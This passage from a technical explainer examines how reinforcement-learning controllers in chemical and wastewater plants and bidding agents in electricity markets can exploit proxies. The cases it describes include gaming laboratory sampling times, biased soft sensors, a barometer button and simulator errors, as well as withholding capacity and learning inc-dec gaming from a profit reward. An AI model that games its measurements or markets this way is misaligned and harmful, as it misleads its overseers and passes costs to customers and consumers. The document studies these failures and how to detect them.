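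One method first trains a policy without margins and simulates many batches with it. The gap between the average and a high percentile of each constrained quantity gives a first estimate of the margin. The method then scales these margins up or down, retrains the policy and simulates again, until the lower confidence bound on the success rate is as close as possible to 99%. It seeks the smallest sufficient margin because, as *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020) also notes, large margins make a policy overcautious and small ones may not prevent violations of the limits.

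Almost 50% of the constraints were violated without margins. With them, all 1,000 simulated batches met both limits, and the final pigment concentration fell by only about 2.4%, from 0.167 to 0.163.

None of the 1,000 simulated batches failed, so the true failure rate is below about 0.5% with 99% confidence, provided real batches vary as the simulated ones do. The simulation assumed a 10% variation in three growth parameters, and the guarantee doesn't apply if the real organism varies more. The search also tests several policies and keeps one that passes, which lowers the confidence level unless the engineer repeats the check on fresh simulations.

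A chance constraint also doesn't limit how bad a failure can be. In the car simulation, the multiplier on the worst outcomes would meet a requirement that 90% of episodes have no violation, even though the worst 1% of its episodes have a cost of 39 or more. That may be acceptable if a failure means slightly off-colour paint, but for the pressure in a vessel, the size of a rare breach matters more than its frequency.

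### Blocking actions before they happen

Unlike the other methods, which shape what the controller learns, a filter checks each proposed action before it reaches the plant and replaces any that would break a limit. Filtering is simple when the limit applies to the action itself. Singh and colleagues clip every proposed setting to its permitted range, and Ni and colleagues suggest building the range into the last layer of the neural network. A valve limit enforced this way holds from the first step of training, however poor the policy is.

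A filter that limits the result of an action must predict that result, and it is only as reliable as its prediction. Suppose the reactor's filter uses a model that overstates purity by 0.1 points. It wrongly permits severity 7, where the true purity is 98.8%. Profit rises with severity throughout this range, so the controller settles at severity 7. The filter reports no violations because it checks purity with the same model.

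A filter that checks only one step ahead can also let the plant reach a state from which no safe action exists. If the water in a tank is at 7.1 metres and a storm brings in more than all the pumps can remove, every action breaks a limit of 7.2 metres, and the filter should have intervened an hour earlier. The filter therefore has to predict far enough ahead to keep a safe action available, and it needs a fallback for when its predictions fail, such as handing control to the baseline controller.

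A filter with a margin for model error usually gives the strongest protection for a hard limit on a well-understood quantity. Penalties suit limits that the plant may occasionally cross at a known cost. A plant can use both, since a penalty in training reduces how often the filter has to intervene.

### Protecting an unmeasured quantity with a tighter bound

A customer who asks for a purer product can protect the catalyst by accident, as in the earlier example. A designer might do so deliberately by setting a purity bound above what the customer needs. In the invented reactor, a bound of 98.95% would hold the severity at 5.5, close to the true optimum, while 99.1% would be too strict and reduce true profit to 57.6. The margin for random variation calculated earlier also reduces wear, so it lowers measured profit by 11 but true profit by only about 0.4.

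This protection works only if the controller has no other way to raise purity. Suppose the plant adds a purification step, where each unit of purification costs 2 and raises purity by 0.1 points. With a bound of 98.9%, the controller now runs at severity 9 and uses three units of purification.

| Plant | Purity bound (%) | Severity | Measured profit | Catalyst wear | True profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
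| Reactor only | 98.9 | 6 | 84 | 21.6 | 62.4 |
| With purification | 98.9 | 9 | 93 | 72.9 | 20.1 |
| With purification | 99.1 | 9 | 89 | 72.9 | 16.1 |

Tightening the bound further no longer reduces wear and only makes the controller spend more on purification. This would not be visible in the plant's historical data, because purity and wear moved together while severity was the only setting.

The link can also weaken without new equipment. If a cleaner feed raises purity by 0.2 points at every severity, the bound of 98.9% permits severity 8 instead of 6, and true profit falls from 62.4 to 44.8. A tighter bound can even make an omitted quantity worse. In the wastewater simulation, for example, the stricter phosphorus limit raised greenhouse gas emissions.

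Before relying on a tighter bound, the designer should list every action that can improve the measured quantity and check how each affects the unmeasured one. If any action improves the measured quantity without helping the unmeasured one, a profit-maximising controller is likely to use it. A direct cap on severity at 5.5 would have limited wear in the reactor both after the purification step was added and after the feed changed.

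## Measuring quality with sensors, estimates and delays

A purity bound protects the customer only as well as the plant can measure purity. If a reading equals the true purity plus an error e, keeping the reading at or above 98.9% guarantees only that the true purity is at least 98.9% minus e. The purity filter in the previous section failed this way because its model overstated purity.

A constant error loosens or tightens the bound. An error that varies with the controller's actions is worse, because the controller can move towards conditions where the error favours it. Training favours whatever earns more while the readings stay within bounds, whether the product is pure or only reads as pure. Since impure product is usually cheaper to make, the policy tends to end up where the readings overstate purity. This can happen without any intent to deceive, and without the controller having any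 information about the true purity.

### Slow laboratory samples

Many quality measurements come from a laboratory. *Gradient descent–based linear regression*, a study of an industrial wastewater plant in Kayseri, Turkey, notes that waiting for laboratory results delays decisions. Online instruments are faster, but biofilm, particles and harsh chemicals make them unreliable.

Suppose operators sample the reactor once per eight-hour shift, always in the same hour, and the reward penalises only failed samples. If purity responds quickly, the controller can run at severity 6 in the sampled hour and at 10 in the other seven. It then averages 98 an hour, compared with 84 for running steadily at 6. Every sample passes at 98.9%, although the product is at 98.5% for the other seven hours. A policy can learn this timing from the clock or from any reading that regularly changes just before a sample.

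Random sampling times remove the pattern but require a larger penalty. A weight of 80 per percentage point deters a breach when every hour counts. If only one hour in eight counts, the weight must be 640. A composite sample, which collects a little product throughout the shift, covers every hour but tests only the average, so good hours can offset bad ones.

### Soft sensors and past operation

A *soft sensor* uses quick readings, such as temperatures and flows, to estimate a quality that is slow or costly to measure. *Multi-task and few-shot learning in virtual flow metering (2023)* points out that these estimators are most valuable where measurements are scarce, which is also where a model learned from data can be expected to perform poorly.

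The reactor's severity has so far combined heat and feed rate. The controller can now set them separately, each from 0 to 10, and the true purity is 99.5 − 0.05 × heat − 0.05 × feed. If past operators always set the two to the same value, a soft sensor that uses only heat will learn 99.5 − 0.1 × heat, which fits the historical data perfectly.

| Operation | Heat | Feed | Soft sensor (%) | True purity (%) |
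|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past practice at the bound | 6 | 6 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| More feed | 6 | 10 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| Less heat and more feed | 4 | 10 | 99.1 | 98.8 |

In the last row, the estimated quality improves while the product gets worse. Testing the soft sensor on more historical data would not reveal the problem, because heat and feed always moved together in that data.

*Causal feature selection framework for stable soft sensor modeling (2026)* warns that inputs chosen for their correlation with quality may predict it poorly, and proposes choosing them by their causal influence on quality, including how long that influence takes to appear. This should help when the inputs vary independently enough in the data. In this example, feed and heat never vary independently, so the engineers would need a trial that changes feed without changing heat.

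Some designs train the estimator and the controller together. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control (2024)* suggests that reinforcement learning could connect the two through a single reward. But if that reward is mostly profit, training can favour an estimator that overstates purity. An estimator used to enforce a quality bound should therefore learn from independent quality measurements rather than the controller's reward.

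### Drifting and faulty instruments

Physical sensors can also develop faults. *Fault detection and diagnosis of the wastewater nitrate and nitrite sensors* (Luca, Simon-Várhelyi and colleagues, 2025) simulated five faults in a sensor at a Romanian treatment plant: a constant error, a drift, a wrong gain, random noise and a stuck reading. A conventional controller held the reading at 0.01 milligrams of nitrogen per litre. The constant error was −0.0098, so a controller that keeps the reading on target would hold the true concentration at 0.0198, almost double the target. The stuck sensor read exactly 0.01, so the controller had no error to correct, whatever the true concentration was.

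With a profit-maximising controller, the direction of the error also affects whether anyone notices it. If the reactor's purity reading drifts 0.1 points too low, the controller reduces severity to 5 and hourly profit falls from 84 to 75, which someone will probably investigate. If the reading drifts 0.1 points too high, profit rises to 91, which may look like better control.

The controller may also influence the drift. Suppose deposits make an analyser read high and the controller can postpone cleaning to save production time. A policy that learns on the live plant then gains from both the extra production and the looser bound when it postpones cleaning. Cleaning or recalibration suddenly corrects the reading. *A Holistic Evaluation of Multivariate Statistical Process Monitoring* notes that recalibrating a wastewater sensor often makes its recorded value jump with no change in the water.

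### Why the best estimate is usually too high

Even unbiased random errors cause problems when a controller searches for the best action. Suppose it compares n actions with the same true value, and each estimate has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. The action with the highest estimate then has the largest error.

Let Φ be the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable and φ its density. The probability that all n errors, measured in standard deviations, are below x is Φ(x)ⁿ. Differentiating this gives the density of the largest error, nΦ(x)ⁿ⁻¹φ(x), so the winner's estimate is too high on average by σmₙ, where

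mₙ = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx.

The value of mₙ is 0.56 for two actions and 1.54 for ten. For 100 actions, *Calculating the expected range of normal samples (2026)* gives an expected gap of 5.015 standard deviations between the highest and lowest values. By symmetry, the expected highest value is half that gap above the mean, or about 2.5 standard deviations.

The actions need not be equally good for the highest estimate to be optimistic. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that requires only unbiased estimates. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the truly best action's estimate, which on average equals that action's true value. That true value is at least as high as the winner's. So on average, the winner's estimate can't be below the winner's true value. *Optimizer's Information Criterion (2023)* derives the same optimistic bias for decisions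 that minimise a cost estimated from data.

The average overestimate is smaller when the actions differ in true value. For three equally good actions, it is 0.85σ. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, find that it is still 0.54σ when the true values are one standard deviation apart, even though the best action is chosen 73% of the time. Their original paper reported 0.22σ because of a simulation error.

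Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the average overestimate as σmₙ√(1 − λ) when true values are also normally distributed, where λ is the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences. Error therefore accounts for a share 1 − λ of the winner's apparent advantage over the average. In the earlier example of 100 feed and temperature combinations, that share was half. Errors that all actions share have no such effect, because they don't change the ranking.

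The same search weakens a quality bound. Suppose 100 settings all produce impure product, and each has a 1% chance of appearing acceptable. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one setting passes is 63%. Neighbouring settings on a real plant usually have similar errors, which lowers this chance. But unlike random noise, errors in a fitted model persist, so a policy can return to the same faulty prediction every hour.

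### Plant models with false optima

A *surrogate model*, such as the neural network that estimated blade fatigue in the wind-farm study, is a fast approximation that replaces a detailed simulation or measurement. Its errors can affect the reward, the quality bound and the predicted consequences of every action.

Documented cases of a learned plant controller exploiting a soft sensor or a sampling schedule are hard to find, in simulation or on real plants. This is only weak evidence that such exploitation is rare, because a plant that relies on the faulty reading would record no violation. The closest evidence comes from economic optimisers that use a wrong plant model.

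In *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026) simulated a plant that makes vinyl acetate, a chemical used to produce plastics. The optimiser chose three feed rates, a recycle fraction and a temperature. The simulated plant had a single best operating point. The training data covered exactly the range the optimiser could search, so the models never had to extrapolate.

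One type of model combined known mass balances with neural networks for the reaction rates, and the other learned all the reactor's behaviour from data. On validation data, the first type's errors were about 2% of the average concentrations and the second's were about 5%. Twenty versions of each, with different random starting weights, made very similar predictions. But when the simulated plant ran at the settings the models recommended, its worst-case profit fell short of the best possible by just over 30% for the first type and more than 50% for the second.

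Small prediction errors can matter this much because profit at the best point was only 7.4% of revenue, so a 2% error in predicted revenue equals 27% of profit. The models also had several false optima, although the plant had only one optimum.

Poor data did not cause the loss, which was only 1.3% when Dake and colleagues fitted the correct rate equations to about 0.25% of the data, with 1% measurement noise. Neural networks trained on the reaction rates, which plants can't normally measure, also found the right optimum, but further training on concentrations moved them away from it. A model can therefore fit the measurements closely and still get the trade-offs that determine profit wrong.

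The optimiser tested in the study lost profit but did not break a quality bound. A reinforcement learning policy trained in these models would encounter the same false optima, though the study doesn't show how often it would settle at one.

*Reinforcement learning based optimal control of batch processes* (Yoo, Kim and colleagues, 2021) shows a predictive controller exceeding quality limits in a simulated polyol reactor. With a correct model, the controller finished with 1,974 parts per million of unreacted feed, just under the limit of 2,000. When one reaction-rate parameter was 10% lower than the model assumed, the figure rose to 2,445, and the product also exceeded its limit for unsaturated chains, an impurity.

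Yoo and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning controller on batches with the parameter up to 10% above or below its normal value. The controller kept unreacted feed within the limit throughout, but in the batch with the low parameter it exceeded the limit for unsaturated chains by 7%, while the predictive controller exceeded it by 2%. With the parameter at its normal value, it also made 16% less product than the predictive controller.

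### Changing a predictor instead of its cause

A reading can predict quality well until the controller changes the reading directly. Ashton (2021), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrates this with a toy problem about a dog that wants to go for a walk in the sun. High air pressure makes sunshine likely in the next period, and a barometer usually indicates the pressure correctly. But the barometer has a button that sets its reading to high without changing the pressure or the weather.

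Going out without a coat earns 8 in the sun and −8 in the rain. Going out with one earns 4 in the rain and −8 in the sun. Waiting or pressing the button earns −1. When the pressure in each period is independent of the last, the best strategy is to wait for a genuine high reading and then leave without a coat.

Ashton trained two standard algorithms, A2C and DQN, ten times each with the pressure hidden. A2C learned to wait in every run and earned an average of 4.15. In all ten of its runs, DQN pressed the button whenever the reading was low and then left without a coat, and it earned 2.05. Leaving without a coat earns an average of 5.12 after a genuine high reading, when the chance of sun is 82%, but an average of zero after a button press, when the chance is 50%.

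Ashton suggests that DQN failed because it learns from stored steps that don't record whether the dog had just pressed the button, so genuine and false high readings looked identical. A2C learns only from its current policy, which may have helped it, but Ashton doesn't test this explanation. Ashton acknowledges that adding previous actions to the observations might solve this toy problem. On a real plant, hidden causes can act over much longer periods.

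Ashton also mentions a 2018 experiment by Ha and Schmidhuber in which an AI system learned its own model of the computer game *Doom*. The system sometimes found strategies that worked in the model but failed in the game.

A plant simulator can cause a similar problem. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment (2026)* tested a simulator by changing the planned oxygen level in two periods of operation. Lowering the oxygen reduced the predicted ammonium in both, although the bacteria that remove ammonium need oxygen. The paper warns against treating this as a general rule and suggests that switching between aerated and unaerated conditions might explain it. Alternatively, the plant's existing controller may have added oxygen when ammonium was high, so that high levels of both occur together in the data. If the prediction is wrong, a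 controller trained in this simulator would be rewarded for cutting aeration, both for saving electricity and for an improvement in water quality that would not occur in the real plant.

### Training with delayed readings

Delays make it harder to connect an action with its result. A controller that adds a chemical and measures no immediate change may add more, then overshoot when the first dose takes effect.

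In *Application of Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms in Optimizing Wastewater Treatment*, Mohammadi, Ortiz-Arroyo and colleagues (2024) trained controllers to remove phosphorus by dosing two metal salts. They used a simulator fitted to two years of data from a Danish plant. The reward was the negative of the cost of chemicals and phosphorus tax, multiplied by a penalty that grew steeply at high concentrations.

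Three controllers were trained: one with no delay, one with a constant delay, and one with random delays in both its readings and its actions. The two delay-aware controllers also received the delay lengths and a record of recent actions as inputs. The table shows results over about 720 steps, with costs in Danish kroner.

| Controller | Phosphorus (mg/L) | Chemicals | Tax | Total cost | Deviation from target | Total reward |
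|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing PID | 0.98 | 503 | 2,421 | 2,925 | 24.2% | −7,275 |
| No delay | 0.85 | 2,850 | 2,127 | 4,977 | 19.2% | −6,941 |
| Constant delay | 0.69 | 2,091 | 1,781 | 3,871 | 9.8% | −4,971 |
| Random delay | 0.62 | 1,074 | 1,579 | 2,653 | 5.6% | −3,294 |

The random-delay controller had the lowest phosphorus and cost 9% less than the existing one. The paper attributes the savings to lower chemical use, but its figures show chemicals costing more than twice as much with this controller as with the existing one. The savings came entirely from a lower phosphorus tax, which depended on concentrations the simulator predicted.

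The test used the same simulator as the training. If the simulator overstates how much phosphorus a dose removes, training would favour that dose and the test would overstate its benefit. The comparison also puts the existing controller at a disadvantage, because Mohammadi and colleagues replayed its historical doses instead of letting it respond to the simulated concentrations. They don't state what delays applied during the test, so it's difficult to say how much of the difference between the learned controllers came from handling delays.

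### Correcting for measurement and model errors

The simplest correction is a larger margin from the bound. If true purity and the estimator's error each vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05 points, a 99% pass rate requires a margin of about 0.16 points, compared with 0.12 for a perfect estimator. Searching through many settings requires a still larger margin. If 100 settings are all exactly at the limit and their errors are independent, keeping the chance of any false pass to 1% requires a margin of 3.7 standard deviations of the estimator's error, compared with 2.3 for one setting.

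Another correction is pessimism, which subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each estimate. Suppose one action has an estimated hourly margin of $1,300 with a standard deviation of $200, and another has $1,200 with a standard deviation of $20. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves $1,100 and $1,180, so the controller chooses the second action. A Bayesian version moves each estimate towards a prior expectation, and moves it further when the estimate is noisier. Ben-Haim notes that the probability distributions this requires are hard to find in practice.

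Pessimism works only if the uncertainty estimate covers the relevant errors. Mohammadi and colleagues used two networks to estimate future reward and took the lower estimate, but both networks learned from the same simulator and would share its errors. In the vinyl acetate study, the twenty versions of each model agreed closely on the validation data, so differences between their predictions were a poor indicator of error. Their recommended settings differed much more, so comparing those is a better test.

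Plant data can also correct for errors in the model. A common method, *modifier adaptation*, corrects the optimisation problem without changing the model's parameters. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers (2021)* describes the procedure: apply the recommended setting, measure the plant, add correction terms to the cost and constraints, and repeat. If a model predicts 98.9% purity at severity 7 and an accurate assay finds 98.8%, the correction is −0.1 percentage points. The next optimisation then chooses severity 6, which meets the bound.

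If the error changes with the operating point, the method must also correct the slopes, which Dake and colleagues note are still difficult to measure on a plant. The model also needs the right curvature near the plant's optimum. One of their models had a false optimum where they expect the method to fail.

Updating a surrogate as the policy improves can make it less accurate for some conditions. *Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Benard convection (2026)* studied a fluid heated from below. A surrogate trained on random actions couldn't predict the two-cell flow that better policies produced, so learning stalled. A surrogate trained on actions from the developing policy could predict that flow, but it was less accurate for the four-cell flow at the start. New data should supplement the old data instead of replacing them.

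A policy can also continue learning on the plant, but it still needs an accurate reward. In *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning*, Zhuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a controller after changing the volume of a simulated reactor. The controller observed only temperatures because concentration is hard to measure in real time, yet its reward depended on concentration. A simulator can supply that value immediately, but operators of a real plant would have to wait for an assay or use a soft sensor, whose errors would enter the reward.

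### Checks that reveal the problem

The most direct check is an independent laboratory assay of samples taken at times the controller can't predict, with the results kept out of its training data. The laboratory should use a different method from the online instrument, because two instruments with the same weakness can give the same wrong reading.

A mass balance can also expose a false reading. Suppose 1,000 kilograms of a raw material enter a plant each hour. Reactions consume 940, and 45 leave in a waste stream. If stocks are steady, the remaining 15 must be in the product, so a soft sensor that indicates only 5 is probably wrong. But a 1% error in the feed meter could also explain the 10-kilogram difference. Averaging over several weeks reduces random errors in the flow meters but not a constant bias, so the engineers need to calibrate the meters before they conclude that the soft sensor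 is wrong.

Statistical monitoring compares many readings at once. Luca and colleagues use principal component analysis, which summarises how readings normally vary together and flags combinations that don't fit. A new controller changes those relationships even when every instrument works, so an alarm after the changeover doesn't by itself prove a fault and should be checked with an assay.

When a new controller replaces an old one, the most informative comparison is the estimator's error before and after the change. Suppose 30 assays under the old controller show an average error of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.05 points. If 20 assays under the new controller show an average overstatement of 0.06 points, the difference is about four times its standard error and very unlikely to be chance. The average soft-sensor reading may stay the same despite this larger error. A change in feed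 could also cause the shift, so the operators can briefly return to the old controller to see whether the error disappears.

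## Profit as the reward in electricity markets

The market operator's settlement statement gives a trading desk's profit to the cent, so the desk doesn't need a soft sensor to measure it. But power markets pay generators for services such as meeting demand or relieving an overloaded line, and the rules define each service by something simpler, such as an accepted bid or a change from a schedule. A bidder can sometimes collect the payment without providing the service. The market's payment rules are therefore also a proxy objective, and the owner of a bidding agent cannot correct them.

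### From the day-ahead auction to delivery

Most physical trade in electricity happens the day before delivery. In the *day-ahead auction*, the market operator accepts the cheapest offers for each hour or shorter period until they cover demand, and the most expensive accepted offer sets one price for everyone. In this invented example, demand is 1,000 megawatts and the generator is the 100-megawatt unit from earlier sections, with fuel costs of $40 per megawatt-hour.

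| Plant | Offer (MW) | Offer price ($/MWh) | Accepted (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Nuclear | 480 | 20 | 480 |
| The generator | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Second gas plant | 130 | 55 | 120 |
| Oil | 100 | 70 | 0 |

The second gas plant sets the price at $55, so the generator earns $1,500 an hour, as before. A company too small to move the price does best to offer power at its running cost, since a higher offer can only reduce its sales.

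European auctions set one price for a whole zone, often a whole country, and ignore the limits of the power lines inside it. If the auction schedules more power in the north than the lines can carry south, the system operator has to order *redispatch*, in which plants in the north reduce their output and plants in the south increase theirs. Hirth and Schlecht explain in *Market-Based Redispatch in Zonal Electricity Markets* that the law often obliged generators to take part and compensated them for their costs. Germany and Austria still pay this way. Britain, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden and Finland let plants bid to provide redispatch, according to Holmberg (2024) in *The inc-dec game and how to mitigate it*.

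Redispatch moves production from one place to another. *Balancing* keeps total production equal to total consumption from second to second. The operator usually reserves capacity in advance, then pays for energy if it uses that capacity. A company that departs from its schedule pays or receives the balancing price for the difference.

### An agent that bids for profit

The tutorial for ASSUME, a software framework for simulating electricity markets, builds a typical bidding agent. The agent observes forecasts of the market price and of *residual load*, which is demand minus wind and solar output, along with past prices, its plant's current output and its running cost. Its neural network produces a number between −1 and 1, which the software multiplies by the maximum bid price. The result is the price at which the agent offers the plant's full capacity. The basic reward is

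accepted quantity × (market price − running cost) × hours.

The form of a bid depends on the market. *PowerMarketJax* (2026) provides five simulated power markets for training reinforcement learning agents. In one of them, a local market, the agent offers to change its consumption or output when the local grid needs support, and its bid includes a price and a maximum quantity.

In an earlier example, the generator raised the price by offering less power. The ASSUME agent always offers the full capacity, but a high bid can have the same effect. If it offers the generator's 100 megawatts at $69 instead of $40, the cheaper plants can supply only 910 megawatts, so buyers still need 90 from the generator and the price rises to $69. The generator's profit for the hour rises from $1,500 to $2,610, and buyers pay $14,000 more.

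The tutorial suggests an optional regret term, which penalises a plant for failing to sell profitable capacity. For a running plant, the term is a tenth of the profit missed on the unsold capacity. Here that is 0.1 × 10 × 29 = $29, which leaves the reward at $2,581. The term discourages an agent from losing sales through clumsy bidding, but it barely affects one that gives up a few sales to raise the price. The tutorial treats this behaviour as expected, and a later chapter examines how an agent exploits its market power.

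### Withholding capacity

A company withholds capacity *physically* if it doesn't offer an available plant, and *economically* if it offers the plant at a price it expects the market to reject. Either way, it loses the margin on the unsold power and gains from a higher price on the rest. Suppose withholding 100 megawatts raises the price by $5 per megawatt-hour and loses a margin of $15 on each megawatt-hour withheld. A company with 1,000 megawatts gains $4,500 an hour from the higher price and loses $1,500 in margin, while a company with 200 megawatts gains only $500 and loses the same $1,500. Withholding is profitable only for companies with more than 400 megawatts, so a profit reward that is harmless in a small company's bidding agent may be harmful in a large company's.

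*Exploring market power using deep reinforcement learning for intelligent bidding strategies* (Kell, Forshaw and McGough, 2020) tested the effect of a bidder's size in a simulation of the 2018 British electricity market, with 60 companies and 1,085 plants. In each run, one company, or a group acting as one, learned how to bid, while all the others offered power at their running costs. The learning agent observed the hour, demand, the market price and the prices of gas, coal and carbon, but not its competitors' costs or bids.

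With bids capped at £600 per megawatt-hour, the average price stayed between £70 and £100 while the learning agent controlled less than about 35% of capacity. Within that range, Kell and colleagues report that the price rose by about 25% once the agent's share passed roughly 11%. When the agent controlled larger groups of plants, the average rose to between £170 and £220. With the largest group, it mostly bid either the maximum or zero. The high bids raised the price, and the zero bids ensured that its other plants sold power at that price.

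The researchers then capped bids at £150, about twice the average price in 2018. With this cap, the average price stayed between about £60 and £80, however much capacity the agent controlled. In further runs with the largest group, the average price rose markedly once the cap exceeded about £190.

The thresholds are approximate because the simulation included companies or groups with 8,664, 14,763, 23,427 and 31,818 megawatts but none in between, so each threshold could lie anywhere in a wide gap. The model also had no network limits. Each group bid as a single company, so the simulation did not test whether separate agents would learn to collude.

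A more serious problem is that the reward was the average market price instead of the company's profit. Kell and colleagues argue that the two are close because a company with a rejected bid receives nothing, but their published formula has no term for rejected bids or for fuel. In the example above, if the generator bids $75, the oil plant replaces it and sets the price at $70. The generator's profit falls to zero, but a reward equal to the market price rises to its highest value so far. This may explain why the smallest company in the study, with about 3% of capacity, bid the £600 maximum more often than any other price. A true profit reward would discourage bids that lose too many sales, so the simulation probably overstates how high small companies would bid.

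### Scarcity and manufactured shortage

Electricity markets are sometimes meant to produce high prices. Suppose a plant needed for only 100 hours a year costs £120 per megawatt-hour to run and has fixed costs of £40,000 a year for each megawatt. It must earn an average of £520 per megawatt-hour in those hours to stay open. Under a cap of £150, it would recover only £3,000 of its fixed costs per megawatt and would close, unless someone paid it separately for being available. The simulation by Kell and colleagues covered a single year and left out investment, so it could show the benefit of the cap but not its effect on plant closures.

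The size of a profit doesn't show whether it came from a shortage or from market power. That depends on what the other plants were doing. If the price is £500 and every available plant is running, the price reflects a real shortage, and it gives consumers a reason to use less and investors a reason to build more. If a plant with costs of £60 stands idle at that price, someone has to explain why. Poplavskaya, Lago and colleagues (2021), in *Making the most of short-term flexibility in the balancing market*, note that research on market power in balancing grew out of repeated, unrealistically high prices at times with no apparent scarcity.

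A plant may have good reasons to sit idle during a price spike. It may have broken down, or the spike may be too short to justify starting it. A hydroelectric plant with little water left may be saving it for a more valuable hour, and a battery's owner has to count wear as well as the price of the stored energy. An investigator needs the plant's records to distinguish these reasons from an attempt to create a shortage. The owner of a learned bidding agent needs them too, because the agent receives the same reward for a given profit whether or not it caused the shortage.

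### Selling power and buying it back

Redispatch gives bidders a different opportunity, because a plant can earn more when it is ordered not to run than when it runs. For example, a plant in the north costs €50 per megawatt-hour to run and sells its output in the day-ahead auction at €60. The line to the south is full, so the operator orders the plant not to run, and the plant has to buy back the power it sold. If it pays €50, which is what it saves by not running, it keeps €10, the same profit as if it had run. If it pays only €20, it keeps €40.

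The operator may have to accept €20 because no other plant in the area can reduce its output, but the strategy also works without market power. If the cheapest plants behind the full line will run for €20, that is the local price, and even a tiny plant can sell at €60 and buy back at €20. In Holmberg's model of the strategy, no producer can influence prices.

Once this price gap becomes predictable, it attracts plants that had no reason to run at all.

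| Northern plant | Day-ahead offer (€) | Sells at (€) | Buys back at (€) | Profit (€/MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 50, pays back what it saves | 50 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Costs 50, pays the local price | 50 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Costs 80, offers at cost | 80 | no sale | – | 0 |
| Costs 80, offers below cost | 0 | 60 | 20 | 40 |

The last plant would lose €20 on every unit if it had to run, but its owner expects the grid operator to stop it. The sale worsens the congestion, so the operator has to reverse the sale. If replacement power in the south costs €90 per unit, the operator spends €90 and receives €20, and consumers pay the remaining €70 through their network charges. This strategy is called *increase-decrease gaming*, or the inc-dec game.

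A wind farm behind a congested line can do the same by overstating its forecast and buying back output it could not have produced. On the other side of the line, where power is short, a plant does the reverse by staying out of the day-ahead auction and then selling to the operator at the higher redispatch price.

Energy companies found these strategies without machine learning. The trading company Enron made the inc-dec game notorious during California's energy crisis of 2000 and 2001. Holmberg cites a Bloomberg estimate that overstated forecasts from a group of British wind farms have cost consumers about £100 million a year. Ofgem, the British regulator, studied the congested boundary between Scotland and England and attributed £19–36 million of extra redispatch costs to the inc-dec game and £106–115 million to companies exploiting their local market power. The game therefore costs most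 in practice where few plants can relieve the congestion.

### Learning agents that found the game

In *Exploring Market Designs for Enhanced Flexibility Procurement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zobernig, Fanta and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on a simulated grid with six connection points. The agent observed its own available and running capacity, the weather forecast and market prices from the last three days. It had no information about other plants' costs or the limits of the lines. It chose prices and quantities for each market, and its reward was profit.

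The researchers first gave the agent only the day-ahead and redispatch markets and compared it with a mathematical model that calculates the best strategy using full knowledge of the market. When the agent was limited to the choices available in this benchmark, it earned 99.8% of the benchmark's profit, most of it from inc-dec gaming. It trained on about a thousand repetitions of one simulated day. Real markets change from day to day, so the result shows how easily trial and error can find the gaming strategy in a stable setting, but it is much weaker evidence of how well the strategy would work elsewhere.

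They then added two balancing markets, one for reserved capacity and one for energy. An agent trained on all four markets at once did poorly because it settled on a compromise strategy that worked well in none of them. An agent trained first on balancing, then on redispatch, then on all four together earned considerably more. It still relied on inc-dec gaming, and turned to balancing when changes in wind output or demand made that gaming less profitable.

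Zhang, Montazeri and colleagues (2025), in *Arbitrage Tactics in Local Markets via Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, show how much depends on which profits the reward includes. They simulated ten aggregators, companies that trade on behalf of groups of households, on a local grid with Dutch prices from 2020. Each aggregator first decides what share of its generation to offer in a day-ahead market. The grid operator then pays aggregators to change their schedules when line loads or voltages would otherwise exceed their limits, and a balancing market settles the remaining differences.

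In one version, the part of the agent that bids day-ahead was rewarded only for its day-ahead result, and it offered nearly all its generation. In the other version, its reward covered all three markets, and one large aggregator held back generation at certain hours and bought more expensive power from outside, which cost it an average of €92 a week. The missing generation can overload the local grid, and the operator then pays the same aggregator to relieve the overload. The aggregator's average total profit rose from about €658 to €1,243 a week.

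In one test week, this aggregator sold the operator 68% more flexibility than before. Its highest price rose from €369 to €766 per megawatt-hour, but its average price stayed at about €91, so monitoring only average prices would not have revealed the change.

When all ten aggregators used the wider reward, their combined profit rose by 40.6%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as maximising collective surplus, but the figure leaves out the grid operator, whose payments provided much of the gain. The large aggregator's gain from the strategy depended heavily on its location, falling from 143% to 19% when the researchers moved it to another point on the grid.

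van der Holst, Swarts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Increase-Decrease Gaming with Alternative Connection Agreements*, cite this study and a similar earlier one as evidence that agents can learn the game without knowing others' costs or the network. That is correct, with two qualifications. During training, the networks that evaluated each agent's bids could see the bids and generation of all ten, which no real competitor could. And the only decision the agents made in the first market was how much generation to offer. They had to discover that withholding paid, but the designers had already given them the means.

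*Approximating Energy Market Clearing and Bidding With Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wolgast and Nieße, 2023) describes an agent from Wolgast's earlier work that was rewarded only for profit. The agent learned to operate electrical loads so that the grid needed more reactive power, and then sold it. Grids need reactive power to keep voltages stable, but it delivers no usable energy.

All these results come from simulations. They show that a profit reward is enough to produce the behaviour, but not how often it happens in real markets. Companies' bids in those markets are confidential, and a regulator may find it hard to tell whether a person or a learned policy chose them.

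### The JP Morgan settlement

In July 2013 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power markets, announced a $410 million settlement with a subsidiary of the bank JP Morgan. The subsidiary controlled the bidding for power plants in California and the Midwest. FERC's investigators had identified 12 manipulative bidding strategies that the subsidiary used between 2010 and 2012. The subsidiary paid a $285 million penalty and gave up $125 million in profits. It admitted the facts in the agreement but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules.

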